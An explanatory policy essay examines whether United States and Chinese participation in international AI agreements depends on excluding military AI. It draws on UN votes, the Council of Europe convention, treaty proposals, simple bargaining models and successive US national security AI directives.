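# Whether United States and Chinese participation in AI agreements hinges on military carve-outs

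## AI agreements, participation and kinds of military carve-out

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set out how governments will develop, use or limit the technology. Many contain a *military carve-out*, which is a provision or a limit on subject matter that excludes military AI from the agreement's obligations. Commentators often claim that the United States and China will join an AI agreement only if it has one. The claim matters because developers in those two countries build most of the leading models.

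It is hard to test whether United States and Chinese participation depends on military carve-outs. Journalists use "agreement" for both a president's remark after a meeting and a ratified treaty. They may count a country that stayed silent in a UN session as a supporter. A text can also omit military AI for reasons unrelated to either country's demands.

### Forms of agreement

The loosest form is a leaders' understanding. Two heads of government agree on a sentence or a plan for further talks, usually without signing anything, and each side publishes its own account. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in this way that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an understanding has political weight as long as both governments choose to honour it, but their successors are not legally bound by it.

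A summit declaration creates no legal obligation, but it has a common text and a list of signatories, so outsiders can check who accepted which words. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 produced such a declaration. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) count 62 states among its signatories, along with the African Union and the European Union. China signed the declaration, but the United States did not.

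Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations under the UN Charter. Only the Security Council can pass resolutions that legally bind states, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, part of a United Nations guide for student conferences. The Assembly can still use resolutions to start work within the UN, and it has used resolutions on AI to commission a report from the secretary-general, convene talks in Geneva and create a scientific panel.

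Only treaties are legally binding, and they bind only the states that consent to them. The main example in AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI and human rights. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. A finished treaty can take years to enter into force. Eunews reported that this one needs five ratifications, and in October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one, from the European Union.

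### Grades of participation

Participation here means any recorded acceptance of a text. Attending a summit does not count, though news reports often treat it as a form of support. The table lists acts from weakest to strongest.

| Act | What the state has done | What it owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Sent a delegation | Nothing |
| Joining a consensus | Let a resolution pass without asking for a vote | Nothing in law |
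| Voting yes | Gone on record in favour | Nothing in law |
| Co-sponsoring | Put its name to the draft before adoption | Nothing in law |
| Endorsing or signing a declaration | Put its name to a political commitment | A political promise |
| Signing a treaty | Shown willingness to go on towards ratification | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Ratifying a treaty | Consented to be bound | Full compliance once the treaty is in force |

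The middle of the ranking is debatable. Co-sponsoring belongs above a yes vote because sponsors own the draft and decide which changes to accept. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, another part of the student guide, describes co-sponsoring as giving a text strong support. The table ranks endorsing a declaration above co-sponsoring because declarations usually concern the endorser's own conduct. But a state that wrote a resolution has invested more in it than a state that added its name to a declaration months after the summit.

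Joining a consensus is the hardest form of participation to interpret. The Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, and any single member can prevent it by asking for a vote. A government may join because it has no strong view, or despite considerable objections that would have kept it from voting yes. It may also join to protect concessions it won in the drafting, which it could lose if the majority gave up on consensus and outvoted it. Joining therefore shows little more than that the state found nothing in the text bad enough to force a vote over.

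The UN General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for its scientific panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025, so both the United States and China were part of the consensus. Four weeks later, as Bruun and colleagues recount, American diplomats rejected the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a Security Council debate, and the next day they stayed away from its launch. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Newsday reported that China voted in favor. The same US administration was in office throughout,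 so a change of government cannot explain the change in the American position.

The panel's mandate was limited to non-military AI both in August, when there was consensus, and in February, when the United States voted against. Counting the August consensus as American support would therefore also have wrongly suggested that the carve-out had secured that support.

A resolution adopted by consensus can have strong support. The United States led the work on the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually cited as resolution 78/265. The draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors. By the time the Assembly adopted it ten days later, more than 120 states had joined the United States as co-sponsors, according to SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The official entry, "adopted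 without vote", does not distinguish the government that led the effort from any that only attended the meeting.

Delegations can reduce uncertainty about their motives with an *explanation of vote*, an official statement of why they voted as they did. States that join a consensus without sponsoring the text may also explain their position. These statements are the best public evidence of motive, though governments choose which reasons to disclose.

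Where a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not make a state a party. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature shows that the state is willing to continue the process and obliges it, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention on 5 September 2024 but has not ratified it.

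### Where governments discuss military AI

The General Assembly prepares much of its work in six main committees, which send draft resolutions to the full Assembly. The First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, the Second Committee with economic matters. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI on 24 December 2024, on the First Committee's recommendation, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It had by then adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses. Bruun and colleagues say the UN clearly separates military and peaceful uses of AI.

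The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits outside the UN on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments have met in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026).

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1981 treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Since 2017, a group of government experts has met under the treaty in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

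These forums are relevant to the claim because they deal only with military issues. A general military carve-out would leave a text on military AI with nothing to cover, so a state that accepts such a text there has accepted one without that carve-out.

### Four ways to leave military AI out

The plainest kind of military carve-out is an express exclusion. The preamble of Resolution 78/265 defines the systems the resolution covers as those "in the non-military domain", which limits the whole text to civilian AI.

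A national security exception works differently, because each state applies it for itself. Under Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention, a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. In the explanatory report published with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says the exception covers any type of entity that carries out such activities, which includes intelligence agencies and private contractors as well as the armed forces. The exception is optional, so a government could choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies. Exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

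The third way is for an agreement not to mention military AI. The Paris declaration of February 2025 sets six priorities, including access to AI, jobs and sustainability, and none concerns armed forces. Silence is the hardest of the four to interpret because the drafters may have agreed to avoid the subject or it may never have come up, and a broad phrase such as "AI systems" could still be read to cover military ones. The subject did come up in Paris, since the same summit also produced a separate declaration on human control over AI-enabled weapons.

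Last, the body that hosts the negotiations may have no authority over defence. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe convention puts "matters relating to national defence" outside its scope. According to the explanatory report, the drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excluded defence from all of the organisation's work long before anyone discussed an AI treaty.

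Article 3(2) and Article 3(4) of the convention are very different evidence on whether US and Chinese participation depends on military carve-outs. Negotiators chose to include the national security exception in Article 3(2), so it makes sense to ask who wanted it. Nobody had to ask for the defence exclusion in Article 3(4), so its presence doesn't show whether any government that signed would have refused to sign without it.

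Commentators tend to conflate the national security exception with the defence exclusion. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports the view of Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, that the national security carve-out weakens the treaty, so that it would not cover Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. He is probably right that the treaty would not cover this, but the defence exclusion would rule it out even without the national security exception.

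### One model in a hospital and a targeting staff

Any carve-out must separate military from civilian AI, which is hard to do with general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act defines these models partly by their "significant generality", meaning that they can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build them into their own products.

Suppose a hospital and a military targeting staff, the officers who propose what to strike, license the same model. The hospital uses it to read several thousand patient files and list who should be scanned first, while the officers use it to read several thousand intelligence reports and list which buildings they should look at first. Both rely on the model's ability to read large amounts of text and rank what is in it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab,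 Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), training fixes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them, and no single application reveals them all.

How well a military carve-out works depends on what the agreement regulates. It can work tolerably well if the agreement regulates how AI is used. For example, under a duty to tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them, a hospital would have to comply, while military targeting staff would be exempt. The Council of Europe's treaty takes this approach, and according to its explanatory report, it still covers "dual use" systems insofar as their intended purpose is unrelated to national security. Some cases remain hard to classify. UNODA counts border security and counter-piracy among military and security applications, but in many countries police or coast guards do that work.

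A military carve-out is much harder to write when an agreement regulates the model itself, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by giving inspectors a right to enter data centres, because the same model can serve both a hospital and a military targeting staff. A rule that applies to the whole model also covers the targeting staff's use of it, while a rule that exempts any model with a military customer lets a developer escape by signing one defence contract. Negotiators could try to exempt only models that a defence ministry trains for itself in its own facilities, but the rule would then still cover both uses of the shared model.

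Resolution 78/265 leaves this problem unresolved. It includes "pre-design" and "design" among the life stages of a non-military system, but a general-purpose model does not yet belong to any domain at those stages. The ambiguity has little practical effect because the resolution is non-binding and concerns sustainable development.

Most rules so far have avoided the problem by regulating how AI is used. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, all outside the United States and China, prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A military carve-out weakens the rest of an agreement fairly little when its rules are of this kind. It would do much more to weaken an agreement that limited how developers train their most capable models, since armed forces and hospitals are both likely to want those models.

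## The argument that the two powers will join only if military AI is left out

Some people argue that the United States and China will join an AI agreement only if it exempts military AI. They reason that both governments see military AI as vital to their security and keep it away from outside scrutiny. They add that an agreement without these two countries would achieve little, so negotiators who want one that works must exempt military AI.

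### How strong the premises are

Few people dispute that both governments see military AI as vital. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that competition between militaries can be much more severe than competition between firms, and that states may take significant risks to gain new capabilities. But a government that considers a weapon vital also has more to gain when its rival accepts limits on that weapon. This is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating over nuclear missiles.

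Secrecy is the more serious obstacle. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five security arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. It found that states weigh openness against secrecy, because checks that catch cheating can also expose what a government or company wants to hide. For example, the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information. Such information usually belongs to companies, so exempting the armed forces would not necessarily have resolved that concern.

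Rivals have also shared sensitive technology when it suited both sides. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. How much a government will share seems to depend on what the other side would learn.

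The premise that an agreement without the two powers achieves little is true of some agreements but not others. A rule that hospitals must tell patients about their use of AI helps patients in any country that adopts it. A limit on the most capable models would achieve little without the two countries, because they have so much of the talent and industry. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reports that 28 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from the United States and 26 per cent from China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped developing more capable models, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

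Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if negotiators also have no tolerable way to cover military AI, such as lighter inspections at military sites. A carve-out may also defeat the agreement's purpose, as it would if the agreement limited the most capable models but left the two countries' armed forces free to train them.

### A civilian design and a design that covers armed forces

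Trager and colleagues worked out a civilian-only agreement in some detail. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators hold AI developers to agreed minimum standards, leaving individual firms to their national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

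The design covers only civilian AI, but it also responds to worries about secrecy, which evidently remain even when the armed forces are excluded. National regulators would deal with the firms, so a country with leading developers would not have to show their technology to an international body.

Trager and colleagues count an AI system as civilian unless the state directs its construction for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A commercial model licensed by a military targeting staff would therefore be civilian. Elsewhere in the paper, they base the distinction on the context in which the technology is used, which would make the targeting staff's model military.

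They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private firms lead the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government invested about $3 billion. Second, some civilian rules looked immediately feasible because all the leading AI states, including China, were already discussing domestic regulation. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules shouldn't have to wait for it.

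None of these reasons is that Washington or Beijing would refuse a broader agreement. The slowness of arms control comes closest, but a government that negotiates slowly may still sign. Trager and colleagues also want military rules pursued in parallel, and they expect civilian monitoring methods to be useful there. They leave military AI out to avoid a difficulty, which is a much weaker position than claiming that the two powers will join only if it is left out, and citing them for that claim overreads them. Trager's later work isn't limited to civilian AI either. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) starts from the observation that technologies with military applications may need new forms of governance.

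The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the opposite approach. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

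The draft has no military carve-out. Each party promises not to exceed the training limits or let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so, which covers a defence ministry as well as its contractors. The draft allows exceptions for activities that officials judge safe, and gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

Armed forces would still get some special treatment. Under Article VII, facilities that matter to national security could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and that lighter checks would make the agreement easier to accept, but they insist that someone must still verify that no banned work goes on there. The draft is weaker on suspected secret sites,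 because an inspection at short notice needs consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own bases.

The MIRI draft also leaves much military AI unrestricted. It restricts training, research and chips, but lets people keep running existing models. An army could therefore keep using a permitted model to choose targets. In this respect it is narrower than many proposals on military AI, which concern such uses.

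Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. This obstacle is different from a refusal to include military AI, since a government that sees no danger would reject the limits whether or not they applied to its army. Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical gradual route that opens with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two powers would therefore take up a security matter at the start, whereas Trager and colleagues would give civilian rules priority. The draft shows that an agreement covering military projects can be written, but not that either government would sign one.

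### Four versions of the claim

People who say that the two powers will join only if military AI is left out may mean different things. The table lists four versions of the claim and the evidence that would refute each.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The two powers never join an AI agreement without a military carve-out | An AI agreement that covers military AI and that both powers joined |
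| Sufficiency | The two powers join whenever an agreement has a carve-out | An agreement with a carve-out that either power refused |
| Likelihood | A carve-out makes them more likely to join | Comparable agreements that they joined just as often without a carve-out |
| Inspection | They need a carve-out only when an agreement is binding and has inspections | A binding agreement that both joined and that lets inspectors check military AI |

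Each version can also be true of one power and false of the other, so the American and Chinese records need separate checks.

The necessity version is the one people usually use, and it is the easiest to refute because a single agreement that covers military AI and includes both powers would disprove it. Its defenders may reply that a declaration on military AI doesn't count because it isn't binding. They may well be right, but they would then be defending the inspection version instead.

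Few commentators argue outright that leaving out military AI would be enough to get the two powers to join, but people assume it when they propose a carve-out as the way to bring Washington or Beijing back into negotiations. The United States voted against the appointment of members to the UN's scientific panel on AI even though the panel's mandate covers only civilian AI, which is evidence against that assumption.

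The weaker claim, that a military carve-out makes the two powers more likely to join, is much more plausible but much harder to test. Agreements with and without carve-outs also differ in other ways, such as which body hosts them and how precise their commitments are. A civilian-only text may attract more support because its signatories commit to less. The presence of a carve-out also doesn't show who wanted it, and Schwab and colleagues found that exemptions for defence and national security recur in AI rules outside the two countries. Better evidence would be a negotiation in which one of the two powers objected to military coverage, won an exemption and then joined, or an explanation of vote that gave military coverage as the reason for a refusal.

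Nobody can yet test the inspection version of the argument directly, because no binding AI agreement sends inspectors to military sites. The closest evidence comes from inspection treaties on other weapons. If both powers have let foreign inspectors into military facilities before, that weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since AI may be harder to inspect than missiles.

### When a carve-out pays

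A state has reason to join an agreement when it gains more from other states' restraint than it loses from its own. This assumes the others will hold back only if it does too. Otherwise it would do best to stay out and benefit from their restraint without limiting itself.

Suppose that a government can put numbers on three possible agreements with its rival. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

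| Coverage | Benefit from the rival's restraint | Cost of own restraint | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI only | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian and military AI, verified | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Civilian and military AI, unverified | 2 | 5 | −3 |

A civilian-only agreement places a small burden on a government, 1, and brings a modest benefit, because the rival's army carries on as before. Covering military AI raises the burden to 5, but the benefit rises to 8 if the government can check that the rival is complying. Without verification, it must assume that the rival will cheat on much of the agreement, so the benefit falls to 2 while the burden of its own restraint stays at 5.

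With these numbers, a carve-out benefits the government only if verification fails. If verification works, the government would join an agreement covering both civilian and military AI, and would prefer it to a civilian-only one by 3 to 2. If verification fails, covering military AI means a loss of 3, and the government joins only if the agreement exempts the military.

A government has to decide whether to join before it knows how well verification will work. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that verification succeeds. Its expected net gain from an agreement covering both civilian and military AI is then 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 3. This is positive when *p* is above one half, so the government would then join without a carve-out if it had to. It exceeds the net gain of 2 from a civilian-only agreement when *p* is above five sixths.

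When *p* is between one half and five sixths, the government would rather have the carve-out but doesn't need it. At *p* = 0.7, for example, full coverage is worth 1.2, which is more than no agreement but less than the civilian-only one. In this range, the likelihood version of the claim could be true while the necessity version is false. The government's diplomats would also have good reason to say that military coverage is unacceptable, because the bluff might win them the agreement they prefer. This is a reason to be careful with official refusals, even though they are among the best evidence available.

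Inspections may also reveal military secrets. Call the harm from this *s*, and suppose that verification is certain to work. The net gain from full coverage is then 3 − *s*. The government prefers a carve-out if *s* is above 1, and refuses to join without one if *s* is above 3. The inspection version of the argument assumes that *s* is this high. That is a real possibility, but people who say that armed forces will never admit inspectors tend to overlook that inspections also raise the benefit from 2 to 8.

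All of these quantities can change. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more transparency in an AI agreement as they perceive greater risks. A government more alarmed about AI would see more benefit in its rival's restraint and find a given loss of secrecy easier to accept. Wasil and Durgin collected statements up to 2024 in which experts in both countries warn of AI that escapes human control, though these warnings don't necessarily influence their governments. Better technology could also make verification more reliable and less revealing. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verifying AI agreements may be suitable for cooperation between rivals because it carries relatively little risk of helping the other side.

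The model treats each government as a single actor, although a defence ministry and a foreign ministry may disagree about what a secret is worth. It also leaves out that both powers must gain from an agreement, so if only one of them needs a carve-out, that one can refuse to join without it. The loss of 5 assumes that the government keeps its promise. A declaration may require an army to do only what it already does, in which case the government loses almost nothing by signing and can accept it without verification or a carve-out.

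### How much an agreement asks and how many states join

A declaration that requires little of its signatories illustrates a more general problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, even with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues accepted this but thought it was weak evidence of cooperation, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's *depth* by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

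Evidence from participation has the same weakness. If both powers endorse a declaration on military AI that changes nothing their armed forces do, the necessity version of the argument is false as literally stated, but we learn little about how they would respond to a deeper agreement. Any count of signatures must therefore be paired with an estimate of how much each agreement required of its signatories.

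How much an agreement demands also affects who joins. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would either attract many members but demand little, or demand a lot but attract few, and later climate negotiations bore this out, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Each state bears the full burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit, so states are more tempted to leave the effort to others when an agreement demands more. A military carve-out makes an agreement less demanding, and its supporters hope this will attract more members.

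In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) modelled agreements that members must find worth keeping because no higher authority enforces them. He found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. This is mildly encouraging for a deep agreement between the United States and China, since an agreement needs at least two members. An agreement between only these two may not be enough, though, because Scher and colleagues expect that if only they stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

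Other researchers doubt that the trade-off is so general. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that it follows from assuming that all members must set their policies at the same level. If members can take on different obligations, the trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems. The MIRI draft applies a similar idea to facilities instead of countries, with lighter inspections at sensitive sites. This eases the terms that armed forces find hardest to accept while keeping those forces inside the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parties may see different rules for different sites as unfair.

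A study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, found that specific obligations reduced participation but that monitoring and enforcement did not. Assistance to members and procedures for settling disputes raised participation substantially. These findings count against the assumption that states avoid agreements because they would be monitored. They are weak evidence about agreements covering armed forces, however, because measuring air pollution doesn't reveal how a country plans to fight a war.

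Barrett later argued, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy, and he recommended splitting the problem into separate but linked agreements. Trager and colleagues propose a similar split for AI, with civilian rules now and military rules negotiated in parallel. If the military negotiations take place, leaving military AI out of the civilian agreement only moves it to a separate one.

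Barrett's warning about trade restrictions applies most strongly to the United States and China. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would put real pressure on a small country that depends on foreign AI. But the two powers could fall back on their own developers and large home markets, and other countries would hesitate to cut themselves off from the leading models. Since other countries can do little to penalize the two powers for staying out, an agreement has to attract them mainly by its terms.

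## How United States policy separates military AI from civilian AI

Presidents of both parties have put military and intelligence AI under different rules from other federal AI. This looks like good evidence that the United States would want the same separation in an international agreement. The main policy documents have changed a great deal since 2023, and several are no longer in force.

| Document | What it governs | Status in early December 2026 |
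|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Federal AI policy generally | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Budget office memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | Agencies' civilian AI | Replaced by M-25-21 in April 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, and its framework (October 2024) | Military and intelligence AI | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Military and intelligence AI | In force |
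| Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2012, rewritten January 2023) | Autonomous weapons | 2023 version apparently in force, update overdue |

### Executive Order 14110 and the budget office rules

United States policy separates military from civilian AI by whether a system is a *national security system*, a category from information security law. The category covers government systems used for intelligence, codes, command of armed forces or weapons, systems critical to military and intelligence missions, and systems that hold classified information. It does not cover routine administrative systems just because the Pentagon uses them. An AI tool that checks soldiers' pay would therefore normally count as civilian, while one that sorts intercepted messages would count as a national security system even if a civilian agency used it.

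In December 2020, Donald Trump excluded defence and national security systems from an order on trustworthy AI in government. In Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden similarly told the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, to coordinate their use of AI except in national security systems. The office's memorandum M-24-10 then required safeguards such as testing and impact assessments when AI affected people's rights or safety, but the memorandum did not apply to AI used as part of a national security system.

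Biden's order also gave officials 270 days to draft a separate memorandum on the military and intelligence AI systems the order left out, including ways to manage their risks to people's rights and safety.

Older law explains much of the split. Congress had already given the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence the same information-security powers over their most sensitive systems that the budget office holds over other agencies' systems. Anyone writing AI rules for the whole government would have encountered this division. Because the boundary was inherited, like the defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention, it is weak evidence of what a government would demand in a negotiation.

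The boundary between military and civilian AI also mattered less when Biden regulated models instead of uses. His order required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This domestic rule covered the most capable models regardless of who would use them, so a developer could not avoid it by having the Pentagon as a customer.

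In one passage of the order, Biden extended the separation to diplomacy by asking the secretary of state to lead efforts "outside of military and intelligence areas" to explain American AI policy to allies and partners. He did not tell diplomats there to refuse an agreement that covered military AI, and within a year he had given the State Department a broader task.

### What NSM-25 prohibited and what it allowed agencies to waive

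On 24 October 2024, Biden signed NSM-25, the national security memorandum he had ordered. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and a companion framework limited how they could use it.

The framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not rely on it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The nuclear rule repeated a commitment from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. Three weeks after the framework appeared, Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle, so the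 United States was evidently willing to affirm with China at least one rule it had set for its own military AI.

Other uses were *high-impact*, which meant that agencies could go ahead only if they assessed the risks, tested the system under realistic conditions, trained its operators and kept monitoring the results. These uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action.

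The framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive these precautions for a particular system if the officer found in writing that the precautions would increase the overall risk, seriously impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. Those grounds are broad, and the agency that wanted to use the system also decided whether they applied. Waivers covered only the precautions for high-impact uses and did not lift the bans.

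NSM-25 had a section on international governance. In it, Biden wrote that AI would need new global norms and gave the State Department 120 days to produce a strategy for promoting them. The strategy had to cover dealings with allies, competitors and institutions such as the UN. It also had to promote responsible use of AI in national security, drawing on the US Political Declaration on military AI. Military and civilian AI were thus part of the same diplomatic strategy. The deadline fell after Biden left office, so the section is better evidence of his administration's intentions than of anything the United States later negotiated.

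### What NSPM-11 orders

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office but left NSM-25 in place for more than 16 months. On 5 June 2026 he replaced it with NSPM-11, which GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes as an effort to speed up AI adoption and protect advanced models from foreign theft.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to a "national security enterprise" made up of the Defense Department (which the administration also calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. Trump organised the policy under the headings of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers, make the most advanced models available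 without delay, and adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test them and may not use them for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting the civil liberties obligations.

Trump set deadlines for more detailed rules. Officials had 90 days to issue a policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such AI. Under section 3(c), the policy should, to the extent appropriate, "maximize consistency" with the rules for other systems, including the budget office's M-25-21. The civilian rules are therefore the starting point for the national security policy, although that qualification leaves officials a lot of room to depart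 from them.

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Trump did not name the companion framework, but it was issued under NSM-25, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. The public text of NSPM-11 does not repeat the framework's bans or high-impact categories.

Commentators disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from caution to speed, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the language on rights as lip service. The former officials Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less critical in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change because both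 memorandums make humans in the chain of command accountable for AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

Horowitz is right about the general principles, but the details have changed considerably. In 2025, an officer could check a list to see whether a particular use was forbidden. The public text of NSPM-11 mostly refers officers to existing law and to guidance that has not yet been written.

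### Vendors that can switch off a model

The most distinctive part of NSPM-11 concerns private companies. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American personnel depend, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Trump backed this by requiring agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policies in section 2. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House. Unlike Biden's waivers, which released agencies from safeguards, these exceptions let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop.

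According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such weapons might become critical to national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough for them. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

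In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the dispute with Anthropic was still going on in October.

Section 2(c) is evidently aimed at vendors, but it could also matter for an international agreement. Suppose an agreement let an international body order developers to shut down a dangerous model, and a military targeting staff relied on that model. The developer would need to be able to disable a system the armed forces depended on, and American agencies are under orders to prevent that. A carve-out for the armed forces' copy would remove the conflict, but the government could instead reserve the right to approve each shutdown, or the president could change the memorandum.

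This is a reason to expect American resistance to some kinds of agreement. It applies much less to a limit on training new models, which would not switch off anything already in service, and not at all to a declaration on how armed forces use AI.

### The autonomous weapons directive

The longest-standing American rules on military AI are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon published the current version in January 2023.

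The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Some systems are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

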